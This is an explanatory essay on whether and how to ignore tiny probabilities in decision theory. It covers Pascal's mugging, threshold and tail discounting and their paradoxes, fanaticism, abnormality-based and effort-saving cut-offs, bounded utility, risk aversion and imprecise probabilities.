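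In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024), Martin Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to order a nuclear strike unless his victim hands over a wallet. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, and a nuclear war would kill several billion people, then keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. Giving the story a lower probability doesn't help much, since the victim can always think of further harms that a nuclear war would cause.

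Some philosophers think standard theory can deal with the mugger. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest that there are "many muggers", so the tiny chance of a vast reward for paying may be matched by other tiny chances of vast rewards for not paying. This is a good reason to consider more than the possibility the stranger mentions. But the chances would have to cancel almost exactly, because with stakes this large even a slight imbalance would determine whether to pay.

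Those who favour ignoring tiny probabilities disagree about whether rationality requires it. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues only that rationality doesn't require anyone to take account of arbitrarily improbable outcomes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat tiny probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because in cases like these people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor and close to death for nothing. A searcher with only a negligible chance left may stop on Nicholas Smith's view and ought to stop on Monton's. However, Monton lets each person choose the threshold below which probabilities count as zero, and someone who chose an extremely low one could follow his rule and still pay most muggers.

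### Ignoring improbable outcomes

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to cross out every outcome whose probability falls below it, scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate expected utility as usual. This fails when every outcome falls below the threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery that picks a whole number at random, starting from −1, and pays that many dollars. Suppose it has 1,000 numbers, from −1 to 998, and the threshold is 1 in 250. A player would lose money on only one number, and the average prize is $498.50. But each number has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the player crosses out all of them and has nothing left to evaluate.

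Even in ordinary choices, the result depends on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give the example of an even chance of ten more years of happy life. As a single outcome, this easily passes the threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. Kosonen considers counting outcomes as the same when the person is indifferent between them. This helps here but not in Pruss's lottery, where every number pays a different amount.

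Another possible repair is to lower the threshold until some outcomes pass it, but this can also let in the mugger's promise. If the victim expects one of a billion slightly different ordinary days, all equally likely, and gives the promise about the same chance as each of them, a threshold low enough to include the days also includes the promise. In 2023 the philosopher Pietro Cibinel generalized this kind of difficulty, arguing that any procedure a discounter uses to decide which improbable outcomes to keep will either give tiny chances as much influence as expected utility does or lead to circular preferences.

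Ignoring outcomes with tiny probabilities also violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. By this principle, a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1,000,000 is better than no ticket, but someone who ignores that chance is indifferent between them.

Using the improbable outcomes as tie-breakers would lead the person to take the free ticket, but Kosonen shows that this remedy doesn't always work. Her example uses a threshold of 3 per cent to keep the numbers simple.

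| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) | Value after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | $5.05 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $5.00 |

B is the same as A except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in state 2. The total chance of $100 is below the threshold under both options, so the person ignores that outcome. They therefore count the $10 that A pays in state 2 but not the $100 that B pays there. This makes B strictly worse than A, so a rule for breaking ties would not change the ranking.

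### Ignoring improbable states

The discounter could instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as a particular number coming up in a draw. In the last example, that means leaving out states 2 and 3 under both options. A and B then tie, and the tie-breaker correctly picks B. But this method has a problem when there are three options. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 2 per cent.

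| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Kosonen compares the options two at a time and treats numbers as one state when they lead to the same pair of prizes. Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 per cent, which is just large enough to count, so A is worth $20 and beats B. Between B and C, number 1 is a state of its own with a probability of only 1 per cent, so the person ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so the person ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing.

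So A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. This violates acyclicity, the principle that preferences must not form a cycle. A person who keeps swapping one of these options for a better one will never stop.

If the person divides up the states once for all three options, the preferences no longer form a circle, and B is the best choice. But if C then becomes unavailable, the best choice changes from B to A, although neither A nor B has changed. Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids both problems, but it brings back the failure of dominance in the previous table.

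### Cutting off the extremes

Tail discounting, which ignores an option's very best and very worst outcomes when their probability is small, works better. Beckstead and Thomas rank the option's possible outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the bottom tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the threshold, and in the top tail if the chance of doing that well or better is below it. The chooser compares options by the expected value of the outcomes between the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties.

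Pruss has a similar method that keeps the extreme outcomes but makes them less extreme. He splits the threshold probability between the best and worst outcomes, and replaces each outcome beyond a cut-off with the value at that cut-off. With 1,000 numbers and a threshold of 1 in 250, his lottery's two lowest prizes rise to $1 and its two highest fall to $996. The lottery's value correctly stays at $498.50.

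Both methods give sensible answers in the examples so far. They fail a different test, the principle of independence, which is one of the axioms behind expected utility. If someone prefers one option to another, independence says that mixing both with the same chance of some third thing shouldn't reverse the preference. Kosonen's counterexample starts with a choice between nothing and the toss of a coin that either wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. Everyone should prefer nothing. Now mix each with a 98 per cent chance of $1:

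- The safe mixture gives a 98 per cent chance of $1 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing.
- The risky mixture gives a 99 per cent chance of $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000.

Suppose the person ignores the worst 1 per cent and the best 1 per cent of outcomes. The risky mixture is then worth $1, because the million-dollar loss falls entirely within the ignored outcomes. The safe mixture is worth only about 99 cents, because it still has some chance of paying nothing. So the person prefers the risky mixture, however large the loss.

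A trader can make money from this reversal using a money pump. The person starts with the risky mixture. They know that if the 2 per cent branch comes up, the trader will offer to cancel the coin toss for free, and that they will accept. Keeping the risky mixture therefore amounts to holding the safe one, worth 99 cents. The trader now offers to remove the option to cancel for half a cent. The person pays, because $1 minus half a cent is more than 99 cents. They end up with the risky mixture they started with, minus a fee they could have avoided by refusing both offers.

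In a later paper, *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), Kosonen concludes that this undermines the case for discounting. The discounter loses little to the trader, though. With a threshold of one in a million, the trader could charge at most about a millionth of the prize. The preference itself matters more, and Kosonen considers it troubling even if no trader exists. Someone who discounts will run a negligible risk of any disaster, however terrible, for a negligible improvement in the chance of a small benefit. A defender of thresholds could reply that people do this whenever they cross a road to buy a newspaper. But the reply works only if the disaster is of an ordinary size, and the theory allows a disaster of any size.

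### Small chances that keep coming back

Repetition is the most serious problem a threshold creates for anyone deciding when to stop. Suppose a searcher uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and can take up to 100,000 steps. Each step has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and success is worth the effort of 1,000,000 steps. The searcher sees that the first step's chance is below the threshold and quits.

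That is a terrible decision, because the chance that at least one of the 100,000 steps succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000, or about 0.993. Someone who continued until they succeeded or ran out of steps would take about 20,000 steps on average, for a prize worth fifty times as much as those steps. Unlike the parent searching a bedroom for the ring, this searcher has no reason to lose hope after a failure, because each step is as likely to succeed as the first.

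The same mistake can be deadly when the small chance is a chance of harm. Someone who faces a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster 100,000 times, and ignores it each time, will almost certainly suffer the disaster. The risks can also be spread over many people. In Kosonen's example, somebody fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible. If each person ignores that chance, the shot counts as good for everybody, even though it will probably injure someone.

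The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that discounting tiny probabilities goes wrong when choices follow one another over time. Nicholas Smith and Monton replied, as Kosonen reports, that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. Pruss similarly suggests applying the threshold to whole policies. The searcher would then compare taking all the steps with taking none, see that taking them all gives a 99.3 per cent chance of success, and begin.

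Judging choices together solves the problem at the start of the search, but it makes the answer depend on how many steps there are. Two steps have a combined chance just under the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a searcher who is offered two refuses both. Three have a combined chance of about 1.5 in 10,000, so a searcher who is offered three accepts them all. But if the first of the three fails, the combined chance of the remaining two is below the threshold, and a searcher who considers only those two will quit.

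This can defeat the whole plan. A searcher who can predict their own choices knows that they will quit when two steps remain. With three steps left, they can therefore expect to take only one more, and its chance of success is below the threshold, which means they will quit then too. The same reasoning applies with four steps left, with five, and so on back to the beginning. So the searcher never takes the first step, even though the full search is almost certain to succeed.

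One solution is to make a plan and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. The searcher counts the final steps as part of a search that was worth doing as a whole. This conflicts with the principle that only the future matters, which the optimal rules in the previous section all satisfy, but here it wastes only two steps. Kosonen objects to resolute choice because, in the money pump, it would require the person to go through with a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $1,000,000 when they could have walked away. She argues that no earlier plan could make that reasonable.

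It is also hard to say which choices are similar enough to judge together. A driver could group today's trip with the other trips this week, with every trip in their lifetime, or with every trip that anyone makes. The first grouping may leave the risk of a fatal accident below a given threshold, but the last makes a fatal accident certain.

But repetition doesn't make every long shot worthwhile. In a story by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a gamble every fifty years. If Pascal loses, everyone on Earth suffers terrible pain until the next offer. If he wins, Satan creates a vast number of happy planets. Even if Pascal accepts all 20 million offers, his chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Yet the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected utility.

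A common argument for maximising expected utility is that it almost certainly gives the best results in the long run, but this doesn't hold in Pascal's case, where maximising almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. Pascal and the searcher with 100,000 steps both face a long series of tiny chances, but only the searcher has enough attempts to make success likely.

### The cost of refusing long shots

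Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulty is much more general than these problems with thresholds. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1 per cent. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

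There are only three ways to respond to the devil's offers:

- A reckless theory says that the final ticket really is better than a certain year of life. More generally, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- A timid theory says that at some point the person should refuse a trade, even though it offers a vastly larger prize for a tiny drop in probability.
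- A non-transitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

Ignoring small probabilities is a form of timidity. So is holding that the value of extra years levels off towards some maximum, which lets a person maximise expected utility and still refuse one of the devil's trades. A threshold gives only limited protection, though. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 accepts the first 9,205 trades and refuses the next. By then the ticket almost certainly won't work, so the person will very probably die that night. The threshold also means treating trade 9,206 completely differently from trade 9,205, although the terms are the same.

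Beckstead and Thomas also object that a timid theory can reject what seems a clear improvement. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a new version, the chance of winning is the same, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 the other 1 per cent. The next version raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves none. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, which means rejecting at least one of the changes.

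Reckless theories, which most recent writers call fanatical, have defenders. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives, and argues that the tiny chance is better if the number of lives is large enough. One of his arguments is that people who disagree must let distant and irrelevant facts affect their choices. If they limit the total value a world can have, for example, the importance of helping someone today may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Kosonen summarises the formal result as showing that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let unaffected parts of the world influence the ranking or sometimes reject an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

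Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, gives another argument for fanaticism, based on fairness to individuals. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 equally likely results, and each result adds a different group of happy people to the world. Each group is large enough to make the world better than some guaranteed good outcome would. The lottery must then be better than the guaranteed outcome, because every result is better.

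A rearranged version of the lottery creates all 1,000 groups if the first result comes up and none otherwise. Each possible person still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a happy life. If two lotteries are equally good whenever they give every individual the same chances, the rearranged lottery is also better than the certain good, even though it fails 999 times in 1,000. With more groups, the chance of success can be arbitrarily small.

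Tarsney isn't convinced, and shows that this argument's principles contradict one another once lotteries can have infinitely many possible results. The St. Petersburg game raises a similar difficulty for fanatics. If the game is worth more than any finite sum, it is worth more than every prize it can pay. So a player should always give back their winnings, however large, to play again, and should never stop.

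But Tarsney also argues, in the book and a 2025 paper, that thoroughly rejecting fanaticism almost inevitably leads to circular preferences. For example, a person who is certain to die might be able to buy up to a million doses of a drug, each of which costs a cent and lowers the probability of death by one in a million. Someone who gives no weight to such a small difference would prefer no doses to one, one to two, and so on up to a million. Yet nearly everyone would rather pay $10,000 for all the doses than buy none and die.

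Tail discounting avoids this circle because the person ignores small chances of death rather than small differences in the chance. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, they would be willing to buy doses until the risk fell to about that level. This stopping rule is much better than ignoring every small reduction in risk, but it leads to the money pump.

Tarsney concludes that rational people may be fairly fanatical or fairly anti-fanatical, and that only the most comprehensive versions of either attitude are irrational. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* also resists the recent arguments for fanaticism. His example is a choice between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and a research project with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The project is worth a billion lives in expectation, but most people would still give to the charity.

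Given these results, no theory satisfies every attractive principle. The results count against thresholds, but they don't show that expected utility with unlimited values is correct, because the mugger and the St. Petersburg game are still problems for it. For the choices most people face, the least damaging option may be to value outcomes on a scale that levels off, although anyone who does this has to accept that making a large enough disaster even larger hardly makes it worse.

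### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith proposes defining negligible risks by abnormality instead of probability. On his account, a person may ignore a possibility if, given their evidence, it would require much more explanation than its absence. If the mugger really could start a nuclear war, that would take a lot of explaining. If ticket 48,213 wins a fair lottery, there is nothing to explain, since some ticket had to win. Every outcome of a large lottery is improbable, but none is abnormal, so Smith's account doesn't allow a person to ignore them all.

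The difference also matters in a search. Suppose the parent has a thousand identical boxes, and the ring fell into one of them at random. Each box has a tiny chance of holding the ring, but finding it in any particular box would need no special explanation, so the parent can't dismiss the boxes one by one. Finding the ring in a sealed tin that nobody has opened for a year would need a very strange explanation, so the parent may skip the tin.

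In the formal version, each state S has an ordinary probability and a degree of abnormality, ab(S), which is either a non-negative whole number or infinity. The person sets a limit t, leaves out every state with ab(S) > t, and calculates expected utility from the remaining probabilities. On Smith's theory, choosing by ordinary expected utility is also rational, so a parent who opens the sealed tin makes no mistake.

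Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raised three objections, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* ("normic" is his word for this kind of risk). One is that the theory can violate dominance. If one action gives 1 unit of utility in every state, and another gives the same except for a loss of 1 in some abnormal state, a person who ignores that state will be indifferent between them. Smith is prepared to accept this, but he also offers to break such ties by ordinary expected utility. Although this tie-breaker failed for improbable outcomes, it works here because the person ignores the same states for every action.

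Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people could ignore dangers that are cheap to prevent, such as treatable diseases. Smith replies that abnormality depends on evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may disregard Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but not after finding a bite or a rash. This reply is convincing for the holiday but less so when a precaution costs almost nothing, because the theory would still allow the person to skip it.

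Their final objection was that nobody should ignore the most severe risks, such as the risk from building materials that emit high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith answers that low average levels don't make a high reading abnormal. A high reading would need explaining only if something, such as a careful test, had shown that these particular materials were safe. But he agrees that his theory lets people ignore some extreme dangers, and he thinks it should. For example, he thinks a driver choosing between two grocery shops may decide by distance and price, even if one route passes diplomatic buildings where a collision could injure an envoy, ruin vital negotiations and start a nuclear war.

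Repetition is a problem for this theory too. In Smith's mathematics, "at least one of these things happens" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal thing on the list, so abnormality doesn't add up over many occasions as probability does. If a fatal accident on one short drive is abnormal enough to ignore, so is at least one fatal accident in 100,000 such drives, even if the chance of that is 99 per cent. The theory still allows the person to use ordinary expected utility and take care, but it doesn't require them to. It also gives no method for measuring how much explanation something needs, which a designer would want before building the rule into a machine.

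## Whether ignoring tiny chances reflects limited reasoning or values

The contradictions that thresholds produce matter less if a threshold is only a shortcut. People accept occasional wrong answers from a shortcut because it saves time, but they have less reason to accept them from a theory of what is worth caring about.

### Cut-offs as a way to save effort

In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007), a legal scholar, asks whether government officials should make decisions depend on whether some probability is below a low cut-off, such as a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Adler begins with an imaginary official who has unlimited memory, can instantly work out any logical or mathematical truth, and has a probability for every possible outcome, but doesn't know which outcome will happen.

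If an official chooses by expected utility and can calculate exact answers without effort, a flood that overtops a levee gets less weight as its probability falls, but the official never suddenly starts ignoring it. Treating a small probability as zero might give nearly the same answer most of the time, but this official has no reason to accept even a small error.

Adler reaches the same conclusion from several other moral theories. Someone who judges each policy by its worst possible result has to consider every outcome that has any chance of happening, however remote. Adler argues that believing in rights doesn't justify a cut-off either. If somebody plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and the bomb kills you, the low probability is a poor excuse. Driving to work also puts pedestrians at slight risk and doesn't seem to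 wrong them, but Adler thinks the drive is acceptable because it has benefits that the game lacks.

Much of this argument depends on expected utility being the right theory of choice under uncertainty, so it won't persuade someone like Monton, who rejects that theory. But the argument does show that officials who accept it need a practical reason for using a cut-off.

Saving effort is the most promising reason for ignoring tiny chances. Suppose a full analysis of a hazard takes 100 hours, a rough check takes 2, and 90 per cent of hazards fall below the cut-off. Officials who check every hazard first and fully analyse only the rest spend an average of 12 hours per hazard. But if the check requires a detailed risk assessment that takes 95 hours, the average rises to 105, which is more than the 100 hours per hazard needed to analyse everything.

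The philosopher Avram Hiller also holds that rules of thumb for small risks are compatible with maximising expected value. One reason, suggested by Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply, is that if the tiny chances on each side roughly balance, a limited reasoner who ignores them all will come closer to the result of the full calculation than one who counts only the mugger's offer.

### Imagining a hundred scenarios

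An agent could also overlook most tiny chances without deciding to ignore them. Suppose it estimates an action's value by imagining 100 scenarios, drawn at random in proportion to their probability, and averaging the results. The chance that a one-in-a-million event appears in at least one scenario is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100, or about 1 in 10,000. The mugger keeping his promise is far less likely than that event, so it would almost never appear.

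This agent needs no threshold and no limit on how much it can value an outcome. It overlooks less as its computing power grows. With about 693,000 scenarios, it has a 50 per cent chance of including the one-in-a-million event, and with about 3 million, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

When the event does appear among the 100 scenarios, which happens on one occasion in 10,000, it makes up a hundredth of the sample, so the agent treats it as 10,000 times more likely than it is. The agent's estimates are right on average, but that is little help in any one decision, because over 10,000 such decisions it will ignore the danger nearly every time and wildly overreact about once.

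A better method is to deliberately look for rare but important scenarios and then correct for having oversampled them. A surgeon who goes through a list of rare complications before an operation does something similar. So sampling can explain why an agent with limited computing power overlooks remote dangers, but such an agent can still check for them.

### Whether a cut-off saves any thought

Perhaps nobody can apply a cut-off sensibly without doing the hard thinking it was meant to save. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, point out that a sensible cut-off depends on how many people face the risk. If each person in a village of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, probably nobody will die. A much smaller risk, 1 in 10¹² per person, would kill about 100 million people in a population of 10²⁰.

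Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million risk of death. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that it kills anyone is about 1 in 1,000, so the town council ignores it. If 10,000 such towns do the same, about ten people will die.

To prevent this, someone has to apply the cut-off to the whole population at once. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator who tried would also have to consider future generations and the other chemicals companies are likely to introduce, which no limited reasoner can do. They conclude that a cut-off either ignores deaths that are almost certain or is too difficult to use, and that a properly applied cut-off doesn't save the effort Adler hoped it might.

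A cheap screening rule avoids part of this dilemma, because officials only need an upper limit on the harm they might be ignoring. Suppose preventing a death is worth $10 million, a full analysis of the chemical costs $500,000, and a rough check shows that the risk is at most one in a million per person. For a town of 1,000 people, the expected harm is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ × $10 million = $10,000, so a council acting alone is right not to pay for the analysis. Across all 10,000 towns, the expected harm could reach $100 million and a shared analysis would cost each town only $50, so the councils are wrong to decide separately when they could share the work.

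Officials don't need an exact forecast of the future either. If they allow for 100 similar chemicals and companies introduce 1,000, the officials will overlook up to ten times as much harm as they meant to, which is bad but limited. Lundgren and Stefánsson therefore seem too pessimistic about ordinary hazards. But the rule needs a limit on how bad the outcome can be. Without one, even a tiny probability can carry any amount of expected harm, so the rule can't justify dismissing Pascal's mugger.

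Lundgren and Stefánsson's example of playground paint is a more serious problem for cut-offs that still apply after someone has assessed the risk. An analyst has to rank two paints only by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the extra risk is below the cut-off, the analyst must report that the paints are equally good. But the analyst has already assessed the risk, so ignoring it saves no effort.

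Applying a threshold requires estimating the probability first, and people often save more effort by never considering a possibility. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) argues that a limited agent must first choose a "small world" (Savage's term for a simplified version of a problem) and calculate only within it. A poker player considers which of the 52 standard cards an opponent may hold. The probabilities of those cards add up to 1, so the player has in effect given any other card a probability of zero, without estimating its chance or comparing that chance with a threshold. If a card outside the 52 turns up, the player should switch to a different model.

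Greco also retells Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to identify and ignore irrelevant facts. The robot sits outside the room, adding thousands of facts to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes. An agent that compared every remote possibility with a threshold would also spend its time on possibilities it was meant to ignore.

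Greco admits that nobody has a good account of how to choose a small world or when to replace it. Adler's shortcuts face the regress of deciding how to decide, because officials would have to do the full calculation to find out whether they could skip it. The usual theory of when to gather more information doesn't help, because officials would have to repeat the calculation for each thing they might learn. Adler therefore thinks that some cut-offs are probably justified, but that nobody can yet say which ones.

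### Living only once

Some people would ignore a tiny chance even if thinking took no effort. Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that because "one only lives once", a person should avoid choices that will very probably make their life go badly.

*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates the idea with two options. Option A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000,000 and otherwise loses 10. Option B gives 990 for certain. A has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, and would almost certainly yield more in total over a large enough number of repetitions. But someone who can choose only once will almost certainly lose 10 if they take A.

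This is a good reason to take B, but it doesn't support the threshold Monton chose for himself, about one in two quadrillion. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is far above that threshold, so his rule would count it in full and recommend A. A threshold high enough to rule out A would also make people ignore many ordinary dangers. The argument that we live only once is also much weaker for a government or charity, whose choices affect many lives.

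A single life also contains many choices. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of moral decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for chances of 1 in 100, because the gains and losses have time to even out, but less so for chances so small that the outcome will almost certainly never happen in anyone's lifetime.

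In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala looks for a rule for setting that threshold. Sotala imagines someone who accepts one deal every second for 60 years, each with a 1 in 10²¹ chance of paying off. After about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that even one has paid off is about 2 in a trillion. Sotala thinks people justify maximizing expected utility by its long-run results, and that no human life is long enough for this justification to apply to these deals.

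The proposal is to ignore a probability p if L × p < R, where L is the number of such deals a person could make in a lifetime and R depends on how risk-averse the person is. With R = 1, the person ignores a chance unless they expect it to come up at least once. Sotala applies the rule to a life of 1,000 units of time and three kinds of action:

| Action | Time it takes | Chance of paying off | Expected utility each time | Expected number of payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value under Sotala's rule |
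|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10¹⁴ | Unimaginably large | About 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

A maximiser would spend the whole life on B and almost certainly get nothing, while Sotala's rule recommends C.

Sotala admits that R = 1 is too high, because people who used it wouldn't wear seat belts. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so R would have to be 0.01 or lower. Sotala has no independent way to set R.

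Readers of the post raised other problems. With R = 1 and a life of 80 years, a person would ignore a terrible disaster that happens every 80.01 years on average, but might devote their life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. The same person would also join an "inverse lottery" in which 9,999 of 10,000 players receive $1 and the other pays $20,000. Players lose about $1 on average, but each one considers the large loss too unlikely to count.

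Sotala's rule depends partly on the agent's circumstances and partly on its values. L reflects how long the agent will last, so an institution that survives for a thousand years should count some chances that a person may ignore. R reflects how much the agent minds betting on things that will probably never happen.

### Giving a tiny chance less weight

Monton and Sotala would ignore a sufficiently small chance completely. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes how someone who does this becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between equal risks of a bad outcome and a far worse one. They also refuse every bet on the excluded possibility. Bounded utility and risk aversion, by contrast, count every chance but change how much it influences the choice.

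If utility is bounded, no outcome can be worth more than some maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enjoys each tablespoon of ice cream equally up to the 32nd and gets no enjoyment from any after that. A St. Petersburg game that pays in tablespoons of ice cream is worth only six tablespoons to this person. The first five possible prizes contribute one tablespoon each to that value, and the infinitely many larger prizes contribute one in total.

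Suppose the best possible outcome is worth a million times as much to Pascal as his wallet. He should keep the wallet if the mugger's chance of delivering is below one in a million, whatever the mugger promises. This threshold depends on the price. Pascal would give up a coin worth a thousandth of the wallet for a 1 in 100 million chance of the best outcome, and he would accept a free chance however small it was.

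In *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), Razdan objects that it isn't obviously irrational to value each additional unit of something as much as the last, and that people who impose a limit to avoid muggers are changing their values to suit their theory. This criticism is fair when people adopt the limit for that reason, but it doesn't apply if they really do get less from each additional unit. The limit creates a more serious problem in decisions that affect many people. Kosonen shows that if a population's value is the sum of the value of its members' lives, a bounded theory can recommend a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some.

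The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion instead changes how much probabilities count. It values an option by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding the value of each further improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. One cautious choice is r(p) = p². The 1 in 1,000 chance in option A then gets a weight of one in a million, so A is worth −10 + 0.000001 × 1,000,010, or about −9, and B is far better.

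For a tiny chance of harm, the same rule has the opposite effect. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million, the chance of avoiding it is 0.999999, which the rule squares to about 0.999998. The disaster then counts as if it were twice as likely. This caution would make a parent give up sooner on a lost ring that was merely valuable, but search longer for one that a toddler might swallow. So this kind of risk aversion can help explain why people turn down long shots, but not why they ignore remote dangers.

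### When the evidence is too coarse

Sometimes a person can't say how likely a remote possibility is, however long they think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats imprecise probabilities as a challenge to expected utility theory, separate from those posed by risk aversion and unlimited value. Rethink Priorities bases its defence of ignoring tiny chances on this imprecision.

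At a well-regulated casino, a gambler knows that the roulette wheel lands on red 18 times in 38 on average. At an unfamiliar casino, the wheel may be fair or may always land on black. If the gambler thinks these are equally likely, red has a probability of about 24 per cent, but that figure reflects uncertainty about which kind of wheel it is, not how often the wheel lands on red. Most of the probabilities that people give to remote dangers and fantastic promises likewise reflect their own uncertainty rather than a known frequency.

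A person's evidence may show that a chance is below 1 in 900 million but not whether it is one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Monton calls such probabilities "amorphous". Suppose a mugger offers a billion dollars for a wallet containing one dollar, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance the offer is genuine. A second mugger may be about to offer two billion for the same wallet. Whether to accept the first offer depends on whether the chance of getting the two billion is above or below 1 in 2 billion, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell.

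This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is. But imprecise evidence doesn't by itself favour zero over the other probabilities in the range. Rethink Priorities discusses a case in which an asteroid is about to kill everyone and a billion people could each fire a missile at it. Each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of working, so together they have a 63 per cent chance of success. If everybody ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. The chances are known in this case, so imprecise evidence can't justify ignoring them.

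Ignoring the chance still seems reckless if all anyone knows is that it lies between zero and 1 in 900 million, because a wasted missile is a much smaller loss than human extinction. Rethink Priorities replies that people may act on a higher probability from the range when an error in one direction would be much worse. Rounding down makes more sense when there are tiny chances both for and against acting, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and steer an asteroid towards the Earth with it.

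The reply is sensible, but it makes the decision to ignore a chance depend on values as well as evidence. It also conflicts with Adler's picture of a perfect reasoner, who has a definite probability for everything. If evidence sometimes supports no definite probability, even someone with unlimited time and memory might have to choose how to treat the range of probabilities.

### The chance that the reasoner has gone wrong

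Razdan is concerned that anyone could control a machine that maximises expected utility if they promised it a large enough reward. Razdan therefore proposes that the machine disregard any hypothesis less likely than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning or perception, which faulty hardware or deception could cause. Razdan suggests that the chance of such a failure might be 1 in 10¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system.

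Suppose a machine gives a stranger's claim a probability of 10⁻¹² and its own failure a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the claim and the failure would both lead to the same experiences, failure remains a hundred times more likely whatever the machine sees. Razdan concludes that no evidence could make the claim credible, so the machine may as well ignore it.

But a failure would seldom produce exactly the same experiences. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, each ticket has a 10⁻¹² chance of winning, yet a machine that reads the winning number in the results should believe it, because a failure could have made it read any of a trillion numbers. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* quotes an older argument that avoids this objection by using the chance that all of a person's neurons rearrange themselves to fake that particular evidence. This chance is greater than one in a googolplex, but so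 small that a threshold based on it would hardly ever affect a decision. And even if nothing could confirm the stranger's claim, its probability would still be above zero, so an agent that maximised expected utility would have to count it.

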